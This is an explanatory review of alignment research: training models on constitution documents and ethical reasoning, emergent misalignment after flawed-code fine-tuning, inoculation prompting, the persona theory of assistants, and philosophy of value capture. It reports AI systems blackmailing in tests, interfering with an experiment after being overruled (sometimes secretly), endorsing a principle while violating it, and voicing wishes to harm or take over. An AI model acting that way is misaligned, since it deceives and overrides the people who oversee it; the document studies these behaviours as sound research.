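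The researchers began with about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a very similar temptation and resists it. Training on these only brought the rate down to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about its role, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant also resisted temptation in these examples, but wrote more about its ethical obligations. The best set brought the rate down to about 3%. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000.

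Two of the published examples show what changed. In the plainer one, an assistant that inspects boats considers sabotaging a competing system, but it mostly discusses boat safety and dismisses sabotage in a sentence or so. In the other, an assistant could falsify performance data to protect itself from an unfair comparison. It works through why this would be wrong, then plans to document the problem and object through the proper channels.

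Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples of admirable reasoning than from examples of correct action alone. That is probably right, but the second assistant also raised an objection openly, which the first did not. Some of the improvement may have come from showing the model a good alternative to misconduct.

Their most surprising result came from conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma and the assistant itself faces no temptation. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automatic defences to act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

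A model trained on three million tokens of such advice misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, about the same rate as a model trained on roughly 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for a much wider range of bad behaviour. That result matters more than needing less data, because a model that has practised on near-copies of a test can pass it without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

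Training on advice about dilemmas did very little to reduce misconduct until the advice was improved by rewriting. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than the starting rate. The rewriting may have added better reasons, or it may just have brought the recommendations closer to the constitution. Training on the same recommendations with the explanations deleted would help to distinguish these possibilities.

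### Knowing the principles and acting on them

A model might learn to recite its principles without being guided by them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this after training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, a combination that cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models had trained on different amounts of material, which weakens this evidence, because more documents could improve memory and conduct separately.

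Models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs as its own.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had a similar experience when they applied these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that their early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Examples caused a different problem. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each of their examples was sensible. But the model learned to ask all the time, even about "What is 1+1?", without learning the reason for asking. Later versions of the training improved conduct in situations quite unlike the examples.

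Baines and colleagues produced the clearest case of a model that endorses a principle and acts against it. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. A charter assigns voyages to qualified crews, with priority for those with the least recent work, while a dispatcher who cares about profit picks the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same crew. When the principles later led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

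They repeated the training after changing 164 of the examples so that the dispatcher violated the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so someone who had only interviewed the two models would have thought they had the same values.

The size of that reversal is understandable. The other 8,028 examples fit both principles equally well, so only the 164 bore on the choice between them, and all of those favoured profit. A sensible learner might draw the same conclusion. Real training data will contain accidental conflicts of this kind, and developers are unlikely to find them all.

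A more capable model might also work out what the documents are for. In the comments on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader suggested that a model which already has a sense of itself could treat the documents as describing what its developers want it to display, and play along. The research team replied that they normally apply the method before the model has learned that it is an assistant with a name, although they did use finished assistants for the email-agent tests. They accepted that a capable model might later realise that some of the documents it had read were synthetic.

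### When every model passes the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. This is progress, but a test that every new model passes can't show which of them is safer or which training method is better.

Newer tests still find misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent. The model running the experiment had already objected on ethical grounds, and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20, but always told the team. Lynch and colleagues searched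 for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't indicate how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

The scenario reveals a possible drawback of teaching reasons. The models that interfered openly seem to have acted on a moral concern, and a model that has learned to care about reasons may decide that those reasons outweigh its instructions. Whether that counts as a failure depends partly on how much authority people want to keep over such decisions.

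It also matters who ran the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues work at Anthropic and studied Anthropic's own models with its own data and tests, so outsiders can't rerun most of that work. They also warn that their methods may depend on details that differ at other companies. Li and colleagues, several of whom also have ties to Anthropic, used open models and released some of the trained versions, so Baines and colleagues could confirm the main figures and find weaknesses in the rest.

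### Does the advantage survive more training?

The documents may help less as the number of training examples grows. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same level of conduct. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without any documents. The documents may only help when examples are scarce, or the test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference.

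Results from further reinforcement learning are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that started with better conduct kept their lead, but the further training was itself aimed at preventing harm. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a harder test of a related method. Researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including why each AI rejected the bad option. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On tests of how it behaved as an agent, it did no better on average than a model that had read about badly behaved AIs, or one that had read neither. The documents were about fictional AIs in general and didn't explain the model's own principles, so the result doesn't directly contradict the work on Claude.

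Other methods can improve conduct broadly without documents that explain a spec. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios meant to encourage beneficial traits. Conduct improved across dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues got a smaller improvement without explaining ethics. They took a set of training chats in which most users make a harmful request or try to get round the model's safeguards. They kept the users' requests the same, but varied the background instructions and added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. Misconduct on the agent tests then fell faster during training.

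## Can imitating one kind of act change the imitator's wider values?

Developers hope that good examples will improve a model's conduct in situations the examples don't cover. The effects of bad examples can spread just as widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and its responses in unrelated conversations then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. An older, different worry about imitation was that a system could copy people accurately while pursuing aims of its own.

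### Could a good copy have its own aims?

David Krueger's 2019 essay *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes this worry. People plan, so a flexible system that learns to reproduce their decisions will probably learn to plan in a similar way, but it is unlikely to match their planning exactly. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something. The system may learn to plan the same way but without the limit, because the rule is simpler without it.

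Suppose a program learns from a baker who orders enough flour each week to make a decent living. If it instead learned to sell as much bread as possible forever, it might place nearly the same orders. But a very capable program following that rule would have reason to acquire money and power and to stop anyone from switching it off, since these help with almost any open-ended aim. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and accepted that small errors of imitation might be harmless.

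Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes a system away from poor imitations. They add that even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like planning without limits, so the two could be told apart in the data. The baker's records, for instance, would include holidays and early closing, which don't maximise bread sales.

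Cohen and Hutter also consider a more devious system, in which one part has its own aims and imitates people during training only to avoid being changed. Such a system must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the part with its own aims only approves that answer. Since this adds nothing to accuracy, they expect training to gradually remove that part or repurpose it.

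One reader objected in a forum discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that nobody has data on what people would do with total power, and that some would surely abuse it. They still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it seemed unlikely to give a system that much power.

Cohen and Hutter make a good case about systems that only imitate, but their argument doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that companies also use to train their models. Being indistinguishable from a human is also a low standard, because a system could meet it by imitating a liar or a bully.

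### Flawed code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples concerned harming people or seizing power. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how far the behaviour had spread. Researchers call this spread beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*.

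In one of their own tests, Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A copy of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while a copy trained on flawed code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun" and went on to describe a killing.

Other training can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects. After learning to give bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used harmless examples in which the assistant expresses unusual tastes in art and music. The table combines the main results for OpenAI's models.

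| What the model learned to do | Did its other answers become harmful? |
|---|---|
| Write code with security flaws | Yes |
| Write secure code | No |
| Write flawed code that users want for teaching | Not by default |
| Give wrong advice about health, law, cars and so on | Yes, more than with flawed code |
| Give correct advice on the same subjects | No |
| Express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos | Yes |
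| Express popular tastes | No |

So neither fine-tuning on code or advice nor writing flawed code is enough to cause the effect. Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a number and contains no instructions to be malicious in other conversations. The researchers suggest that the training may draw on something the model had already learned.

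Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is by training GPT-4o and 12 open models on flawed code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude any general damage from fine-tuning. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs, and three others did in one.

Other kinds of training can misalign smaller models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to the eight selected questions were then misaligned. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice got worse on the study's main test. However, that test's questions are about harm and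 safety, so training on bad medical advice could lower the scores without changing the models' values very widely.

When a model is trained on flawed code, the wider change tends to come late in training. In five of the seven runs where an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped early, when the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. They call the problem overtraining, but their models saw each example only once, which is quite ordinary, so a developer who wasn't looking for misalignment would have had no obvious reason to stop sooner. The change is easy to reverse, though. Wang and colleagues removed it with further training on about 200 harmless examples.

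### The same code, openly requested

A user teaching a security class may have a good reason to want flawed code, and the teaching row in the table shows that such a request largely prevents the wider effect. *Inoculation prompting* uses this finding in training. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model.

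Tan and colleagues first tried this on two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, all in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then trained another copy with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When asked new questions without that instruction, this copy answered in English, often still in capitals, although it had seen no English answers during this training.

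For the flawed code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model still wrote flawed code once the instruction was removed, but fewer of its other answers were harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The same instruction also worked for the odd artistic tastes.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. This could matter because behavioural cloning uses a logarithmic loss. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61, and training has to change the model a lot. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11, and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish.

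Two further results support this explanation. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention flaws in the code had no protective effect. And after Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well. A parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), accordingly recommends choosing the instruction that best brings out the unwanted behaviour before training.

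Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour altogether. When Tan and colleagues told a model trained on flawed code for teaching "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The original model gave none under the same instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during the inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning. The study covers only two behaviours in two sizes of one model, and its results are correlations. Still, they suggest that a developer who looks only for text resembling the inoculation could miss some dangerous prompts.

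### What sort of character would do this?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic offer a theory that would explain both the spread and the effect of inoculation. They credit earlier writers with the basic idea. A language model first trains on a huge amount of text, and to predict how a story or an argument continues, it has to simulate the people in it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, who answers users. On this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

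A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant means well and a 2% probability that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant puts a security flaw into 1% of its answers by mistake, while a malicious one does so in 50%. One flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the probability from 2% to about 51%. A second raises it to about 98%. But if the user has asked for flawed code, either kind of assistant would provide it, so the probability of malice stays at 2%.

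Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, whereas one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. The theory also fits an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. It would also help explain why documents about a model's principles can change its behaviour.

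Taken literally, the calculation predicts too large an effect. After 6,000 flawed answers, malice would be practically certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the questions chosen in advance. This can be consistent with the theory, because the flawed code also fits sarcastic or incompetent characters, and even a malicious character may behave well most of the time. But unless someone can measure the probability the model assigns to each character, the theory doesn't predict any particular rate. It is also hard for the theory to explain why misalignment appeared late. If a change of character had produced the flawed code, the other answers should have got worse at about the same time, though the tests may have missed small early changes.

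### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded such claims, so Marks and colleagues think these claims come from human characters in the training text.

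They also wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. This suggests that it was drawing on familiar stories, but the opening strongly steered it towards a villain's reply, so the reply is not evidence that the model wanted paperclips.

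The internal evidence is stronger because researchers changed the model's internal activity and saw its behaviour change. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Training on bad advice strengthened a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers boosted this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, it gave misaligned answers. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned models made them behave better.

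Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. They fine-tuned a copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B only on harmless answers, then boosted a single feature, which made 62% of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice had made at most 35% of answers misaligned. Only about a fifth of the features they picked as likely candidates could cause misalignment, but features picked at random almost never did.

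Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. The persona theory can explain this difference, because a reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. Another possible explanation is something in the phrasing of AI-written text.

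According to Vetter and colleagues, language models wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written data, and found broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So there is good evidence that imitating bad answers written by machines can change a model's wider conduct, but much less evidence that imitating ordinary human mistakes does.

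Some language model behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain strings of nonsense can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the system that simulates the character, much as a novelist who knows little chemistry may write a brilliant chemist who gets the chemistry wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any behaviour that doesn't fit could be a failure of simulation.

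### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if training selects a character, that character may not be the only part of the model that pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model has its own alien aims and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part, which would be a version of the older worry about imitation. At the other, the model runs a simulation much as an operating system runs programs, and only the characters in the simulation have goals.

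They also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character to simulate. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system as a whole still deceives the user, but an inspector who searched the model for a dishonest character would find none, because Bob doesn't know the answer and so isn't lying.

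One of their experiments counts against the idea that a fully trained model only predicts text. They wrote a message in which a user is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes, a probability puzzle about dice. If it lands tails, the task will be one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, and it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many versions of the test, the same model before its later training typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This might mean that the model itself has acquired the preferences, or just that the Assistant character's traits affect whatever the model writes.

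Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. A model can easily satisfy its later training by reusing characters it can already simulate, which is a reason to expect the character to matter most. But reinforcement learning can teach superhuman chess to programs that start from random settings and have no human characters to draw on. Much larger amounts of it might therefore give language models goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory was no less useful during 2025, when such training grew a lot, but they did not measure this. The grader's growing influence on OpenAI's o3 could come from a character that wants high marks, as many students do, or from a tendency that the training created directly.

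### How one trained value spreads to others

Training a good value into a model can also have side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They wanted to know whether developers could predict such effects before training.

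They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four open models on one value at a time. They did this in two ways, with pairs of better and worse responses and with examples to copy, and compared the results for 49 of the values. To measure the effect on all 66, they used 11,188 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two values. If a is the model's average score for a value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the spread is

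(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the scenarios that involve honesty. If training on kindness raises this to 70%, the spread from kindness to honesty is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If the rate instead falls to 45%, the spread is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these numbers from how similar the two values are. One method compared the values' written descriptions, using a program that turns text into numbers, but its results barely correlated with the measured spread (0.05). The best methods used the models' internal activity. For each value, the researchers recorded this activity while a model processed responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, then calculated the average difference. Values with similar differences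 tended to strengthen each other in training, with a correlation of 0.45.

The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while spread can differ if, for example, training on kindness affects honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the pairs rank. A developer could therefore use the method to decide which side effects to test for, but would still need to run the tests.

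The scenarios also make the model choose between values, so a model that chooses kindness over honesty more often gets a lower honesty score, even if it would be just as honest as before where kindness is not at stake. The numbers therefore measure changes in a model's priorities, and a negative spread doesn't mean that the model has abandoned a value.

Comparing the text of those supporting and opposing responses worked much better than comparing descriptions of the values, but not as well as using internal activity. Developers who want to know what else will change when they train a model to be kind should therefore look at the model's behaviour and internal activity when it is being kind before relying on their own definition of kindness.

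## Why might people who reason like optimisers lose their judgement of value?

Training a language model on one kind of answer can change how it behaves in conversations about other topics. Some philosophers and management researchers fear that something similar happens to people, and that those who get used to deciding by a fixed objective, usually a number, become worse at asking whether it still matters. As a small example, a woman might climb her office stairs again on a sore knee to reach her watch's target.

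Writers on this subject often treat three different claims as one. For example, a loan officer at a small credit union may have taken the job to help local people start businesses. She might *hand over* her decisions to a program that approves or refuses each loan, and just sign the letters. She might *imitate* the program by scoring applicants herself against a fixed list and ignoring everything else. Or a measure might *capture* her values, so that she comes to think good lending simply means a low default rate.

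Each of these can happen without the others. If she hands over her decisions and spends the time visiting borrowers, she may understand them better. She may follow a list only because she distrusts her own favouritism, and drop it if it leads her to turn away the wrong people. A monthly bonus for low defaults could capture her values even in an office without a computer. So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

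### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known early version of the argument. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's sentences into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes *deciding* from *choosing*, according to the Social Science Research Council's short summary of the same name. Deciding is computation, so it is programmable in principle. Choosing comes from judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

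He argued that important decisions about people, such as a judge's sentence, call for human qualities like compassion and wisdom, which computers will always lack. He concluded that computers should not make such decisions, even if they sometimes get them right, because they would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

That argument is about handing over decisions, but Weizenbaum also worried about imitation. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work, quotes his view that computers had strengthened existing pressures towards an "ever more mechanistic image" of ourselves. He cited the philosopher Hannah Arendt's description of policy-makers who prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated". *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on his book of that name, summarises another of his examples.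 Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think moral objections were enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

No machine made these decisions, so they are at most examples of imitation. The landmine story is also ambiguous. The scientists may have stopped trusting moral reasons, or they may have kept their moral view and picked the argument they thought generals would accept. In the second case, their judgement of value was intact, although they still recommended landmines.

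In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) replied that we can only find out how well a computer makes decisions by testing it. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone inside it could, and a computer may be good at treating infections without ever having had one. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that used over 200 rules to advise doctors on antibiotics and could explain its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor thought that where there is no clear right answer, we can judge a computer by the reasons it gives, as we judge a professor's grading.

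This is a good answer to Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's grounds must always be unacceptable. But the reasons a system gives are weaker evidence than Moor assumed, at least for today's systems. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the model that assigned trading voyages endorsed its charter in conversation but mostly broke it in practice.

Moor accepted one firm limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. These include reducing suffering and searching for truth, and we have no further standard for checking a change to them. He thought this limit would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. However, a machine can affect a goal without anyone deciding to change it. The loan officer may keep saying she wants to help local people while a program's score determines, case by case, what counts as helping them.

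### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, drew a similar distinction in a 2019 book. He called the calculating that present computers do *reckoning* and contrasted it with judgement. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, use this distinction to argue that relying on reckoning will change morality itself. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people form the standard for valuing a case in the course of judging it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

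1. Moral norms influence decisions, and decisions influence norms, because people keep whatever ways of settling conflicts seem to work.
2. Judgement includes finding out which values matter in the case at hand. Reckoning needs somebody to supply the values beforehand, as data.
3. Judgement can make use of reckoning, but reckoning has no room for judgement. So anyone who tries to build judgement into a program has to turn it into reckoning first.
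4. As programs make more decisions, more of our norms will come from reckoning.
5. Morality will therefore become poorer, because it will lose whatever nobody could specify in advance.

Moser and colleagues think this has already begun, although nobody set out to change the norms about health or politeness. People who wear fitness trackers may come to see health as a summary of data points instead of something they feel. Some children have learned to speak to voice assistants in a commanding tone that their parents find rude.

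Moser and colleagues also object to teaching machines ethics from people's recorded choices, such as the public's answers to MIT's Moral Machine, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They say that using such answers in place of judgement reduces judgement to a popular vote and assumes, without argument, that what people prefer is what ought to happen.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose a committee at the credit union sets the weights in a lending formula, reads the cases where the result looks wrong, and adjusts the weights. The committee is using judgement to control the reckoning, and nothing about the formula prevents this. The committee may stop doing so if nobody has time to read the cases, but that depends on how the credit union is run.

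The description of AI in the second step also fits older systems better than language models. When a security engineer asked Claude how much of a power grid automatic defences should control, it declined to name a threshold and asked about an earlier failure. This may or may not count as judgement, but Claude was not applying a number that somebody had given it.

Even if the first four steps are right, a change in morality need not be a loss. Moser and colleagues accept that norms have always changed as technology made new things possible, so they need a separate reason to think this change is for the worse. If the loan officer used to favour her friends, a rule that treats all applicants alike might improve the norms of her office.

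### Australia's robodebt scheme

In 2015, the Australian government set up a programme to recover unemployment and disability benefits that it had paid by mistake. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes how it worked. Previously, a computer had flagged people whose reported income differed from the tax office's figure, and government employees had then investigated whether each person had been overpaid. The new system skipped the investigation, treated every discrepancy as an overpayment and issued a letter demanding the money back.

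Anyone who disagreed had to prove the demand wrong, sometimes for benefits from seven years earlier. If a person didn't reply, the system automatically sent the case to a debt collector. By 2019 the programme had identified an estimated 734,000 overpayments worth A$2 billion, or about A$2,700 each. But hundreds of thousands of the people who got these letters had been entitled to their benefits. Parliamentary reviews later found "a fundamental lack of procedural fairness" and described severe stress and shame among those affected.

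The programme's totals were a poor guide to its success because they included mistaken findings of overpayment. As an invented example, suppose 100 people have a discrepancy and 60 of them really received too much. Careful investigators would report 60 overpayments, while a system that presumes guilt would report 100 and look more productive because of its 40 mistakes.

Robodebt is a clear case of people handing over decisions. The government replaced employees who had judged individual cases with an automatic rule. The machine did not choose that rule, and clerks applying the same presumption by hand would have sent the same letters more slowly, unless some of them had noticed the problem and objected. In 1979, Moor warned about a company announcing that a computer had decided on layoffs when it had only worked out which employees had the least seniority. Weizenbaum feared that people would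 have no basis for challenging a machine's output once nobody was responsible for it, and those who received Robodebt letters were almost in that position.

The scheme is much weaker evidence of imitation. According to the article, it was meant to make decisions fairer and more rational by removing human judgement, with its biases and personal values. So somebody treated machine reasoning as a model to follow, but this doesn't show that anyone's own judgement got worse.

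It doesn't show value capture either. Officials might have run the programme this way because they had come to care more about the amount recovered than about whether people owed it, but they might also have just wanted to save money. Lindebaum and Moser wrote the article with two others, so its reading of the case is not independent support for their theory about morality.

### How a score can replace a value

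*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a more detailed mechanism. In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Something in their surroundings, often an institution, then presents a simplified version of those values, typically a number. They don't adapt this version to themselves, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

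Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

After value capture, some people describe their values differently. Others describe them in the same words but use the metric to apply them, which Nguyen calls *application capture*. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count. Interviewing her about her values would not reveal the change.

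Clear scores have an advantage in private thought because people tend to trust information that is easy to take in, and numbers are familiar to everyone. Scores also bring relief. People playing a game enjoy knowing exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it, and someone who adopts a score as a goal in ordinary life gets some of the same pleasure.

Scores also help people justify themselves to others. When everyone uses the same ranking, a dean can report that a law school has risen six places and be understood immediately. A dean who says instead that the school suits students who want to work with poor families nearby has to explain a lot, possibly to people who have never visited.

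Institutions have good reasons to prefer measures that nobody can adjust. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could measure it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so an official in a distant capital can add acres up. But the official can't tell from the number of acres whether a family can live on them.

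Nguyen's main argument for why value capture is harmful goes like this:

1. People's lives go better when their values suit their own character and circumstances.
2. They find such values by living with them for a while, noticing whether they feel absorbed or miserable, and adjusting.
3. Institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so individuals can't adjust them.
4. Someone who adopts such a measure as a value, exactly as it comes, gives up this adjusting.
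5. Their values will therefore tend to suit them less well.

When Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, he felt misery and dread. The same hobby became restful when he looked for elegant climbs and tried to move on them with control. This argument applies even when people consent to the change in their values. Many buy a step counter because they want it to change what motivates them, but a value they adopted freely can still suit them badly.

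The argument is convincing about hobbies and careers but less so about morality, because values can suit somebody perfectly and still be bad. A contented bully feels no boredom or dread that would prompt him to change, so the argument needs a further premise to show that value capture makes people worse at judging what they owe to others. Nguyen also accepts that some climbers flourish by chasing higher grades, so a ready-made goal can happen to suit someone.

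Nguyen treats the existence of value capture as well documented, and relies most on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into American law schools. Before *US News & World Report* ranked the schools, applicants often had to choose between different missions, such as legal research, corporate work or helping a local community. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that the best school was the one with the highest rank. Some were being practical, since employers look at the rankings too, so an applicant's choice of school can't show whether they equated rank with quality or were thinking of their job prospects.

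The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a better example because no concrete reward depended on it. The committee behind it warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and put great effort into climbing the ranking. They may still have wanted prestige, which is a kind of reward.

People can lose detail from their values even when they write the targets themselves. Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities at a university and wanted it to press for more creative work. But the group needed goals that a changing set of representatives could track for years, and nobody had a measure of creativity. It settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen calls this loss *value swamping* and thinks it is sometimes worth accepting,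 for example to coordinate vaccination or cut carbon emissions. The benefit of a single worldwide standard for enjoying exercise is less clear.

### Does judgement fade without practice?

Aristotle thought that people become generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when, much as a generous person would. If he was right, practical judgement is a skill that depends on practice. People get much of this practice at work, where they decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and how severely to punish. If programs take over these decisions and nothing else provides the practice, people's judgement will get worse. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this kind of loss *moral deskilling*.

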